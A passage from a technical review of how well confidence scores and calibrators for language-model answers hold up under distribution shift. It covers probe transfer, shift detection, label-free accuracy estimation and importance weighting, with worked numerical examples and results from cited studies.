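The method fails on long answers because the score it falls back on ranks them no better than chance. For Llama, the combination's PRR was at most 0.03 under shift. Even on the training dataset it was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone. None of eight other untrained scores was a good replacement, as the best averaged only 0.10 on Llama's long answers under AlignScore.

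The combined score would also need a calibrator, because it is an average of ranks, not a probability. Fitting one on source data is risky because the same combined score could correspond to a different accuracy in deployment. Many source inputs are close enough for the probe to contribute to the score, whereas distant deployment inputs are scored by sequence probability alone. Stacey and colleagues also ranked each score against the whole test set. A service that answers one question at a time can't do this, so a developer would have to rank against a fixed reference set.

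### Better ranking with worse calibration

Another way to use token probabilities is to give them to the probe as extra inputs. Ha and Vo did this with four or five numbers, such as the average token probability and the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Their probe was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Unlike most studies of probe transfer, theirs reports ECE as well as AUROC. These are some of the results for Llama2-7B:

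| Trained on | Tested on | Inputs | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAG (commonsense) | SWAG | Hidden state | 0.776 | 0.125 |
| RACE (reading) | SWAG | Hidden state | 0.534 | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | TriviaQA | Hidden state | 0.796 | 0.140 |
| SQuAD (reading) | TriviaQA | Hidden state | 0.669 | 0.082 |
| SQuAD (reading) | TriviaQA | Hidden state and token probabilities | 0.782 | 0.154 |

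The probe that was transferred from RACE to SWAG has by far the lowest ECE but ranks answers little better than chance, so a developer who chose between these probes by ECE would pick the least useful one.

Across Ha and Vo's 36 transfers with two models, the extra inputs improved ranking (higher AUROC) in 32 and worsened calibration (higher ECE) in 30. Calibration may have worsened because averaging over many trees pulls the forest's probabilities towards the middle of the range, leaving them underconfident once the ranking improves. If so, a calibrator could correct much of the error, but Ha and Vo did not fit one.

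A probe that has lost its ranking ability can also be badly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated probe gave half of its source answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. If it produces the same mix of outputs in deployment but they no longer carry information about correctness, both groups might be right 60 per cent of the time. The average confidence would still match the accuracy, but the ECE would be 0.3. The best a new calibrator could do is output 0.6 for every answer.

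### From short benchmarks to claims in long texts

If large inputs let a probe learn the task, a smaller input should transfer better. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input, including internal variance, which consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third is the entropy of the token probabilities. For Qwen-3-8B, probes tested on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on had an average AUROC of 0.75 with internal variance, 0.64 with averaged hidden states and 0.53 with attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. When the probes were tested on a different dataset with the same kind of task, averaged hidden states did better, with 0.80 compared with 0.76 for internal variance.

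Internal variance also had the lowest ECE of the 19 inputs when the training and test data came from the same benchmark, though it was still 0.15. Srey and colleagues report that under transfer, ranking and calibration did not always improve or worsen together, and some small inputs stayed comparatively well calibrated.

They then trained probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from seven short-answer benchmarks and applied them to long texts that three models wrote on 500 people, places, books and other subjects. One language model split the texts into single factual claims, and another labelled each claim true or false. The AUROCs below are averages over eight of the nine subject areas. The ninth, a first set of biographies, supplied the training claims for the probe in the third row.

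| Confidence score | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Internal-variance probe, trained on benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on 256 biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Entropy, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The internal-variance probe did no better than entropy, which is one of its three inputs. For ranking claims in long texts, the 7,000 graded answers therefore gave no measurable improvement over entropy alone, which needs no graded answers. Some other small inputs and combinations did slightly better than entropy on individual models, but none did clearly better on all three models.

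Labels from the target helped only on subjects close to the labeled claims. For Qwen, the probe trained on 256 biography claims had an AUROC of 0.78 on the first set of biographies, compared with 0.55 for the hidden-state probe trained on the benchmark. The biography-trained probe averaged 0.62 on the other eight subject areas.

These results are for ranking. Calibration is also complicated by wide variation in the share of true claims. For Qwen, 33 per cent of claims were true in the first set of biographies, 67 per cent in a second set with an almost identical prompt, and 89 per cent for books. A calibrator fitted on the first set would probably produce confidence scores that are far too low for books. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because the judge had reference texts only for the first set.

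### Why one study found good transfer

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report much better transfer in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their probes give each token a probability of belonging to an invented entity, such as a false name, date or citation. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. The labels come from a language model with web search, which checked the entities in thousands of long answers on many subjects. These labels are noisy, and a human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50. The main probes' training set had about 25,000 answers, a minority of them short replies to TriviaQA questions.

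They tested the probes on new prompts from the training sources and on two held-out datasets: HealthBench, with long medical answers, and MATH, with mathematical problems. The table compares the AUROC of a linear probe with that of the best of three untrained scores (perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy):

| Test data | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.1-8B, best untrained | Llama-3.3-70B, probe | Llama-3.3-70B, best untrained |
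| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (long answers, in training) | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (short answers, in training) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| HealthBench (held out) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH (held out) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The probes' performance did not drop on HealthBench, and a version that also trained small additions to the model's weights did even better. Obeso and colleagues measured ranking rather than calibration, so a calibrator fitted on the training sources might still have failed on medical answers.

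Training data explains part of the contrast with the other studies. In a controlled comparison, Obeso and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on either short or long answers. When tested on long answers, the probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, and adding more short examples did not eliminate the difference. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. Srey and colleagues' benchmark-trained probes were trained on short answers and tested on long texts, the direction with the larger loss. ProbeDrift's probes also had far fewer training examples, and their labels covered whole answers rather than individual entities.

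How far the inputs shift also matters. HealthBench changes the subject, but the answers are still long factual texts and the probe still scores entities, so this shift is closer to ProbeDrift's mildest setting than to the one where the task changes. MATH is much further from the training data, and the probes still ranked its answers well. For the smaller model, however, the linear probe did no better on MATH than semantic entropy, which needs no labels.

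Stacey and colleagues ran Obeso and colleagues' released probes on their own test sets and found an average PRR of 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. Differences in scoring and grading probably account for some of this poor result. Stacey and colleagues treated each answer as a single entity, and a long answer has many more tokens that could produce one high score. Even on TriviaQA, which was in the probes' training data, the PRR was only 0.37, compared with 0.74 for a ProbeDrift probe trained on that dataset.

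### Reading another model's answers

A probe normally has to be retrained when the developer replaces the model, because the new model's hidden states have different meanings. The developer can avoid this by passing every question and answer through a second, fixed model and having the probe read that model's hidden states. The same question and answer then get the same score after an upgrade, as a calibrator requires.

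Two studies suggest that probes lose little ranking ability when a different model wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues applied probes to answers written by other models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probe's own model. Srey and colleagues ran claims written by Qwen3-8B through the smaller Qwen3-4B. A combination of three benchmark-trained probes had an AUROC of 0.69 on Qwen3-4B's hidden states, compared with 0.67 on Qwen3-8B's. But results varied with the pair of models, and one kind of probe fell to 0.44 when Gemma processed Qwen's claims.

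Processing every answer again with the second model takes extra computation. The second model may also lack the information needed to identify a stronger model's correct answers, and all of Obeso and colleagues' probes did worse on text from larger models. Upgrading the answering model could therefore make the score worse at ranking answers, even if the probe stays the same. The new model's mix of answers could still make the calibrator inaccurate.

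## Detecting shift and telling whether it does harm

A developer can log every question users send but usually has no grades for the answers. The log can show that the inputs have changed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the calibrator still works, because accuracy at each confidence score can stay the same when the inputs change, or change when they don't.

### Three ways to detect a change in the inputs

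The most direct test is a domain classifier, which a developer trains to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts:

1. Label every calibration prompt 0 and every deployment prompt 1.
2. Turn the texts into numbers, such as word counts.
3. Train a classifier on some of the prompts and compute its AUROC on the rest.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two samples apart, and 1.0 means that it separates them completely.

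A second approach measures distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. The developer pools the two samples and counts how many calibration prompts have another calibration prompt as their nearest neighbour. With 1,000 prompts in each sample and no shift, the expected share is 999/1,999, or about half. A share of 0.7 would be strong evidence of a shift. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) derives the exact mean and variance of this count when the sample labels are shuffled at random, which shows how much the share could differ from one half by chance. The method was tested on machine-written text and hallucinations, not on changes in user traffic.

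The developer can also compare the calibration and deployment confidence scores using the Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, this is the average absolute difference between scores of the same rank. If the calibration scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the deployment scores are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the distance is about 0.17.

Comparing score distributions can miss a harmful shift. In the earlier example with common and rare entities, accuracy at a score of 0.8 fell from 0.80 to 0.55. If every answer in both the calibration and deployment data had that score, the distance between the distributions would be zero. The comparison can also flag a shift that doesn't harm calibration, since harder questions can lower scores and accuracy together and leave the calibrator correct.

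### Why the alarm almost always goes off

Text has so many features that two sets of prompts nearly always differ in some of them. For each pair of benchmarks, Afrin and Shihab trained a domain classifier to tell the two apart using the words and word pairs in their questions. The median AUROC was 1.0. Some kinds of text, such as maths problems and chat transcripts, are easy to tell apart, but overfitting may also have contributed. Each classifier had only 24 source texts and 16 target texts, and they did not use cross-fitting, which scores each text with a classifier trained on other texts.

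Large samples cause false alarms even with a single feature. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of scores below each value in two samples and takes the largest difference. At the 5 per cent level, a difference of about 0.19 is significant with 100 scores in each sample, but 0.006 is enough with 100,000 in each, although a change that small would rarely matter.

A more useful comparison is with the variation between random samples of the same traffic. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) makes this comparison with WildChat, a collection of a million real user queries to OpenAI models. It uses MAUVE, which clusters embeddings and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two samples. MAUVE scores are near 1 for similar samples and near 0 for very different ones.

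They also measured harm. For each shift, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on prompts from before the shift and another on prompts that matched the deployment data. GPT-4o then chose the better answer to each deployment prompt. The averages over three base models were:

| What differs | MAUVE | Unmatched model loses | Unmatched model wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
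| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

User groups differed far less than locations, yet the unmatched model lost about equally often under both shifts. Ranking the shifts by MAUVE would have put user group last. The time row is not fully comparable because the matched model's training data came from a period that included the earlier months, which makes the two models more alike. Among the time splits, both the shift and the losses grew with the delay, so distance may be more informative when the kind of shift stays the same. The losses concern answer quality after fine-tuning, and a calibrator could respond differently to the same shifts.

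Alarms that respond to any change are a poor basis for action because, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) argues, they are prone to false alarms when a shift does no harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its original level, and tests for it repeatedly while controlling the rate of false alarms. The choice of loss matters for a calibrator because the Brier score can rise when questions become less predictable, even if every stated probability is still right.

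### What ungraded data cannot settle

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from ungraded deployment data alone. Suppose every deployment input is identical and receives the same score. In world A, the answer is correct with probability 1/4, and in world B with probability 3/4. The developer has the same graded calibration data and the same ungraded deployment data in both worlds, so any procedure must output the same probability q in both. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in world A and |q − 3/4| in world B. Since 1/4 and 3/4 are half a unit apart,

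|q − 1/4| + |q − 3/4| ≥ 1/2.

At least one of the errors must therefore be 1/4 or more. Outputting 1/2 makes both exactly 1/4, so it minimizes the worst-case error.

If we assume covariate shift, enough calibration data will show which of the two worlds is the true one, provided the input also occurs in the calibration distribution. If the input is new, both worlds remain possible even under this assumption. This is a serious limitation for text, where deployment prompts may look nothing like the calibration set.

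The same problem affects estimates of overall accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy under shift can be determined only if the assumptions and the available data together fix P(Y | X) in deployment. Assuming either covariate shift with overlap or label shift is enough to fix it, but the two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates for the same data.

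For example, suppose a model gets half of the calibration questions right. Questions about common entities make up 80 per cent of those it gets right and 20 per cent of those it gets wrong, so its accuracy is 0.8 on common entities and 0.2 on rare ones. In deployment, 68 per cent of questions are about common entities. Under covariate shift, the new accuracy is

0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61.

Under label shift, the share of correct answers π must instead satisfy

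0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.68,

which gives π = 0.80. The ungraded questions fit both answers equally well.

### A lower bound from the change in accuracy

With some grades from deployment, a developer can estimate how far accuracy has moved since calibration. Afrin and Shihab derive what this accuracy gap implies about calibration. Write Q for the calibrator's output, π for accuracy and μ for the mean of Q. The calibration error in deployment is the average distance between Q and the true accuracy at that output:

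CE_dep = E |P(Y = 1 | Q) − Q|.

An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average. The average of P(Y = 1 | Q) is π_dep and the average of Q is μ_dep, so

CE_dep ≥ |π_dep − μ_dep|.

The difference on the right splits into three parts:

π_dep − μ_dep = (π_dep − π_cal) + (π_cal − μ_cal) + (μ_cal − μ_dep).

If the calibrator's mean output matches accuracy on the calibration distribution, the middle part is zero. The other two can partly cancel, but never by more than the size of the smaller one, which gives

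CE_dep ≥ |π_dep − π_cal| − |μ_dep − μ_cal|.

The calibration error is therefore at least the accuracy gap minus the drift in mean confidence. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.55 while mean confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the calibration error is at least 0.25 − 0.05, or 0.20. If mean confidence also falls to 0.55, the bound is zero.

Computing the gap requires deployment grades, so the gap can't serve as a label-free warning. A developer who has those grades can directly use the earlier bound, |π_dep − μ_dep|, which is never weaker than the bound based on the gap and needs no data from the calibration distribution.

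A bound of zero does not mean the calibrator is sound. In Afrin and Shihab's example, half of all answers have a calibrated confidence of 0.25 and half have 0.75, both before and after the shift:

| | Calibration | Deployment A | Deployment B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy at confidence 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy at confidence 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
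| Mean confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The accuracy gap is zero in both deployments, and mean confidence has not changed. Yet the calibrator is perfect in A and off by 0.5 on every answer in B.

### How well the gap predicts harm

Afrin and Shihab tested whether the gap, despite failing in a constructed example, works on their transfers between benchmarks. They estimated it from 16 graded source answers and 16 graded target answers, then correlated it with the change in Brier score that Platt scaling caused on other target answers. The correlation was 0.25 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.55). On answers from the second model, Llama, it was 0.09 (interval −0.11 to 0.34).

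Using some of the same graded answers to compute both the gap and the outcome inflated their correlation to 0.44, because the same chance fluctuations affected both. The correlation also varied with the choice of answers. Across ten random splits, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.45 for the first model's answers and from −0.08 to 0.20 for the second's.

Sampling noise probably explains part of the weakness. With 16 grades on each side and accuracies near one half, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.18, as large as many of the gaps a developer would want to detect. The gap also leaves out direction, which matters because Platt scaling tends to help when the target is harder than the source and to do harm when the target is easier.

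The raw score's error on the 16 target answers was a better guide. In a regression that included the gap and measures of input shift, a raw Brier score 0.1 higher on those answers was associated with a calibrated Brier score about 0.027 higher on the test answers (95 per cent interval 0.008 to 0.043). The result was similar for the second model. The Wasserstein distance between the score distributions had no clear association with the outcome. This regression predicts how large the error will be after calibration, not whether calibration increased it, since a transfer that starts with a very high error can improve and still have a high error afterwards.

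### A certificate that rarely detects failure

Afrin and Shihab also turned the bound into a formal test. It subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the estimated bound, and if the result is still above a chosen tolerance, the developer can reject the calibrator with 95 per cent confidence. For K calibrators, n graded answers and an error probability δ, each estimated mean needs an allowance of

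ε = √(log(4(K + 1)/δ) / 2n).

The test subtracts this allowance four times for the calibration sample and twice for the deployment sample. With six calibrators, δ = 0.05 and 16 answers in each sample, ε is 0.44 and the total allowance is 2.7. No accuracy gap can exceed 1, so the test cannot reject anything with samples this small. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this on their real data, where all 2,688 results were zero.

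They tested larger samples using synthetic populations built from the real scores and grades. A calibrator counted as harmful if its true calibration error was above 0.10. The test detected none of the harmful cases with 256 grades per sample, 2 per cent with 512 and 13 per cent with 1,024. It never overstated the calibration error, so its guarantee held. But it missed most harmful cases, so passing the test is no evidence that a calibrator is safe.

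Part of the problem is that the test estimates the error indirectly, through the accuracy gap. Even with 1,024 grades per sample, the total allowance is 0.33, so the estimated bound must exceed 0.43 before the developer can conclude that the error is above 0.10. A test based directly on |π_dep − μ_dep| would need an allowance of only 0.11. It should detect more failures, though it would still miss one like deployment B.

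### Estimating accuracy without grades

Without grades, a developer can try to estimate deployment accuracy from the confidence scores. The simplest estimate is the mean confidence, which should match accuracy if the scores are well calibrated, as *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes. Using this estimate to check a calibrator is circular, because the estimate assumes that the scores are calibrated.

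Garg and colleagues proposed a less direct method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It sets a threshold so that the share of calibration answers scoring above it equals their accuracy. The share of deployment answers scoring above the same threshold is the estimate of deployment accuracy. In the first section's table of ten answers, five were correct and five scored above 0.8, so the threshold would be 0.8. If only three of ten deployment answers scored above 0.8, the estimated accuracy would be 30 per cent.

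The threshold can be useful even though it misjudges many single answers. Of the five table answers above 0.8, two were wrong, and of the five below, two were right. These errors cancel, and the same cancellation has to occur in deployment:

Accuracy − share above threshold = P(correct and below) − P(incorrect and above).

ATC is exact only if the two terms on the right are equal. Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on image and text classifiers, but they stress that it must fail under some shifts.

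*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used many graded datasets to train a small model that predicts a language model's accuracy on a new dataset from the distribution of its confidence scores. On average, the predictions were as good as estimates from grading 40 answers from the new dataset. No method was reliable in all 12 settings, which covered four models and three collections of question-answering datasets. The approach assumes that confidence relates to accuracy on the new task in a similar way to some of the graded ones.

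Other methods use agreement between models, which also needs no grades. If several models' accuracies before and after a shift lie on a straight line, after a suitable transformation, the rates at which pairs of models agree often lie on the same line. A developer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate each model's new accuracy from its old one. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this with models fine-tuned to find answers in Wikipedia passages and then given Reddit passages. The average error was 3.6 per cent of the true value, compared with 19 per cent for ATC and 31 per cent for mean confidence. The method was unreliable for different pretrained models used without fine-tuning, which is how many developers use them, and it has not been tested on long-form answers.

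Agreement between models is informative only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Samples from one model can also agree because they share a mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement among GPT-4.1-mini's samples had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with correctness on 50 graduate-level science questions.

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) ran the most extensive recent test of accuracy estimation on free-form answers, using nine models and ten maths and science benchmarks. They summarised the entropy of each answer's token probabilities in a few statistics, trained a classifier on these to predict correctness, and averaged its predictions over each new benchmark to estimate accuracy. The median error was 0.20 to 0.27, depending on the model, when they trained the classifier on one benchmark, and 0.06 to 0.16 when they trained it on four.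 Training sets that were all easy or all hard gave the worst estimates. ATC, applied to the highest token entropy in each answer, had a median error of 0.08 over all training sets, compared with 0.13 for the classifier in its standard configuration.

To check calibration, a developer could compare estimated accuracy with the calibrator's mean output, as in the bound above. Because these estimates have an error of 0.08, a difference of 0.05 could be estimation error alone, but a difference of 0.25 would be a good reason to grade some answers.

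The method was less dependable on real user prompts without a single right answer. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro divided such prompts into 11 categories, trained on ten and predicted a language-model judge's average rating for the eleventh. For four of the nine models, predictions correlated with ratings at 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and every interval included zero. Success on the maths and science benchmarks did not reliably indicate which models would do well here. Because the researchers centred each prediction on the average of its training categories, even the high correlations reflect the relative quality of categories, not the absolute level.

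Estimated accuracy for a whole group can also be close to the truth when the scores for single answers are poor. On the maths and science benchmarks, the error in estimated accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones. Some estimates were accurate even though the classifier did little better than chance on individual answers, because its errors cancelled in the average.

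## Reweighting the calibration data

If a developer can assume covariate shift, they can use ungraded deployment prompts to help repair the calibrator. They can see from the prompts which kinds of question have become more common, and give the graded answers to those questions more weight when refitting. This method, called importance weighting, works only if the calibration set contains some questions of every kind that users ask.

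### The identity behind the weights

Write ℓ(g(S), Y) for the loss on one answer, such as the squared difference between the calibrator's output and the grade. The developer wants the calibrator with the lowest average loss in deployment, which is

E_dep[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = Σ_x P_dep(x) Σ_y P_dep(y | x) · ℓ(g(s(x)), y).

Under covariate shift, P_dep(y | x) equals P_cal(y | x), so one can replace the other. With overlap, P_cal(x) is above zero wherever P_dep(x) is, so each term can be multiplied and divided by P_cal(x):

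E_dep[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = Σ_x P_cal(x) · w(x) Σ_y P_cal(y | x) · ℓ(g(s(x)), y) = E_cal[w(X) · ℓ(g(S), Y)],

where w(x) = P_dep(x) / P_cal(x) is the density ratio. Everything on the right comes from the calibration distribution except w, and w needs no grades. Since the two sides are equal for every calibrator g, the one that minimises the weighted calibration loss also minimises the deployment loss.

The identity covers losses computed one answer at a time, such as the Brier score. The ECE is computed from averages over bins, so a developer estimating it for deployment has to compute a weighted accuracy and a weighted mean confidence within each bin.

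The method goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which showed that, with enough data, the density ratio is the best weight when the model can't represent the true relationship, and equal weights are best when it can. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) report the resulting criticism that a flexible enough model should make weights unnecessary. They reply that very flexible models have a huge variance.

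Isotonic regression needs the weights in the 80/20 example as much as Platt scaling does, because flexibility doesn't help when the mix of questions behind a score changes. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) brought importance weighting to calibration by using it to fit the temperature of image classifiers.

### The 80/20 example with weights

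Take 100 graded answers from that example, all with a score of 0.8. Of the 80 about common entities, 72 are correct, and of the 20 about rare entities, 8 are correct. In deployment, the shares are 30 and 70 per cent, so the weights are:

Common entities: 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

Rare entities: 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5

The weighted share of correct answers is

(72 × 0.375 + 8 × 3.5) / (80 × 0.375 + 20 × 3.5) = 55 / 100 = 0.55,

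which is the accuracy in deployment. A calibrator fitted with these weights would map 0.8 to 0.55.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because 20 answers now carry 70 per cent of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would be worth as much:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / (80 × 0.375² + 20 × 3.5²) = 10,000 / 256.25 = 39.

The standard error of the weighted accuracy is about 0.08, twice that of the unweighted one.

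Now suppose the calibration set contains 100 answers about common entities, 90 of them correct, and none about rare entities. The answers all have the same weight, so the weighted accuracy is 0.90 whatever that weight is. Accuracy in deployment is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7r, where r is the accuracy on rare entities. Nothing in the data determines r, so deployment accuracy could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.97.

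A developer can't detect this from the effective sample size, which is 100, the highest possible value, because the weights are equal. The average weight is more informative, since the true density ratio averages 1 over the calibration set when there is overlap, and here it averages only 0.3. But developers have to estimate the ratio, and they often rescale the estimates to average 1, which hides the low average.

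### Getting the weights from a domain classifier

In the example, the kind of entity is known and the shares are easy to count. For real prompts, a developer could try to estimate P_dep(x) and P_cal(x) separately and divide, but Sugiyama and colleagues warn that this tends to work poorly when inputs have many dimensions. The domain classifier from the previous section offers a more direct route. If c(x) is its estimate of the chance that prompt x came from deployment, and ρ is the share of deployment prompts in its training data, Bayes' theorem gives

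w(x) = ((1 − ρ) / ρ) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With 100 calibration prompts and 100 deployment prompts, ρ is 0.5 and the first factor is 1. Common entities appear in 80 of the calibration prompts and 30 of the deployment prompts, so a perfect classifier gives each of these prompts a probability of 30/110, or 0.27, of coming from deployment. The odds are 30/80, which equals the weight of 0.375. For rare entities, the probability is 70/90 and the odds are 70/20, or 3.5.

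The result depends on the classifier's inputs. If they don't distinguish common entities from rare ones, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every prompt, all the weights are 1, and the estimated accuracy stays at 0.80. If they identify the source of every prompt, for instance because a logging system adds a date, the calibration and deployment inputs no longer overlap. The developer needs a representation that keeps the differences that affect accuracy and drops those that only identify a prompt's source. A classifier that takes only prompts as input also can't correct for a new answering model, since the prompts have not changed.

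Large weights are hard to estimate. With equal sample sizes, a classifier output of 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and an output of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, so a small error in the classifier becomes a large error in the weight. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) shows that the mean squared error of the weights is at most (M + 1)⁴ times that of the classifier's probabilities, where M is the largest weight. When M is 3.5, this factor is about 410. The paper's method, TransCal, fits the temperature with a weighted ECE and adds steps to reduce the bias and variance that the weights introduce.

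### What clipping costs

Developers often limit the damage by clipping, which replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. A gentler alternative, which *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) traces to Shimodaira, raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. On the 100 answers above, the results are:

| Weights | Common | Rare | Estimated accuracy | Effective sample size |
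| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 100 |
| Full | 0.375 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 39 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.375 | 2 | 0.61 | 54 |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.70 | 80 |
| Square root | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.68 | 75 |

Every step that reduces the estimate's variance also moves it back towards the uncorrected 0.80. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the calibration set. With these 100 answers, the root-mean-square error is about 0.08 with the full weights and 0.09 with weights capped at 2. With 20 answers in the same proportions, the errors are 0.17 and 0.16, so clipping becomes slightly better.

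*Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm For Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2025) derives general bounds with the same trade-off, in which raising the cap reduces bias but increases variance. Clipping adds little bias when the under-represented group is small. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the largest weight is 21, but the group with that weight makes up only one percentage point more of the deployment data than of the calibration data, so clipping at 1 introduces a bias of just 0.01. In the 80/20 example, the difference in shares is 50 points, and the same cap leaves an error of 0.15. Clipping has a further drawback for methods that promise a guarantee. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) points out that conformal prediction loses its exact coverage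 guarantee when a true weight exceeds the cap.

### Mixed results with image classifiers

When the weights are known, the method works as the identity implies. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, mixed two classes of small images in a ratio of 1 to 4 for calibration and 4 to 1 for testing, so the true weights were 4 and 0.25. Platt scaling had an ECE of 0.163 without weights and 0.040 with them, almost as good as the 0.037 from fitting on labelled target images. For another pair of classes, where the ratios differed less, the weights made no useful difference. Adding noise to the true weights could make calibration worse than using no calibrator.

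Estimated weights are less dependable. Pampari and Ermon tested them on 12 shifts between collections of images of everyday objects, such as from clip art to product photographs. The weights lowered the ECE of Platt scaling in 11 shifts and left it unchanged in the other. They lowered the ECE of temperature scaling in six shifts and raised it in six. Temperature scaling had a lower average ECE without weights, so the weights had less error to correct.

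Park and colleagues also found large gains and large losses. To create more overlap, they retrained part of the network so that a domain classifier could hardly tell source features from target features. These are some of their ECE results:

| Source → target | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and matched features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USPS → MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
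| MNIST → USPS (handwritten digits) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MNIST → SVHN (house numbers) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| DSLR → Amazon (office objects) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

In the third row, most source images had weights close to zero, so a handful determined the temperature, and the results varied widely from run to run. In the last row, matched features without weights also gave 0.21, so the whole gain came from the features. Matching also risks removing the correction, because if it made common and rare entities indistinguishable, all the weights in the 80/20 example would be 1.

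### Controls and benchmark pairs for language models

Afrin and Shihab tried weighting on judges' scores for free-form answers. They first built artificial shifts, with known true weights or shares, from the scores of 12 judges, because a failure on real tasks could have several causes. Each test used 200 source answers and 2,000 target answers, and they repeated it 30 times per judge. The table gives the mean Brier score on the target. The next subsection describes the correction used for label shift.

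| Shift | Plain Platt scaling | Estimated correction | True correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate, with a curve Platt scaling can't fit | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Conditional | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Label | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Natural benchmark pairs | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

The top row shows the earlier test in which accuracy was higher for low scores than for high ones. The shift was so extreme that the true weight of an answer scoring 0 was about 400 times that of an answer scoring 1. Estimated weights did as well as true ones, which is good evidence that the implementation works, but 0.256 is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give.

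Under the mild shift, Platt scaling could already fit the curve closely enough that the weights did not improve calibration, as Shimodaira's result would predict. In the conditional control, Afrin and Shihab kept the distribution of scores fixed and reversed the chance of a correct answer at each score. The inputs had not changed, so the correct weights were all 1 and could not help.

In both covariate controls, the chance of a correct grade depended only on the score, so the controls test whether weights can compensate for a poorly fitting curve. They do not test the 80/20 problem, where the mix of questions behind a score changes. Weights might be more useful there, even when the curve is flexible.

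Weighted and plain Platt scaling had the same mean Brier score on the natural pairs, the 448 transfers between benchmarks. The weights came from the word-based domain classifier described in the previous section. It could usually separate the two benchmarks completely, so they had almost no overlap in this representation. Afrin and Shihab clipped the weights at their 95th percentile and rescaled them to average 1. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of a possible 24, so the weights were nearly equal and the fit hardly changed.

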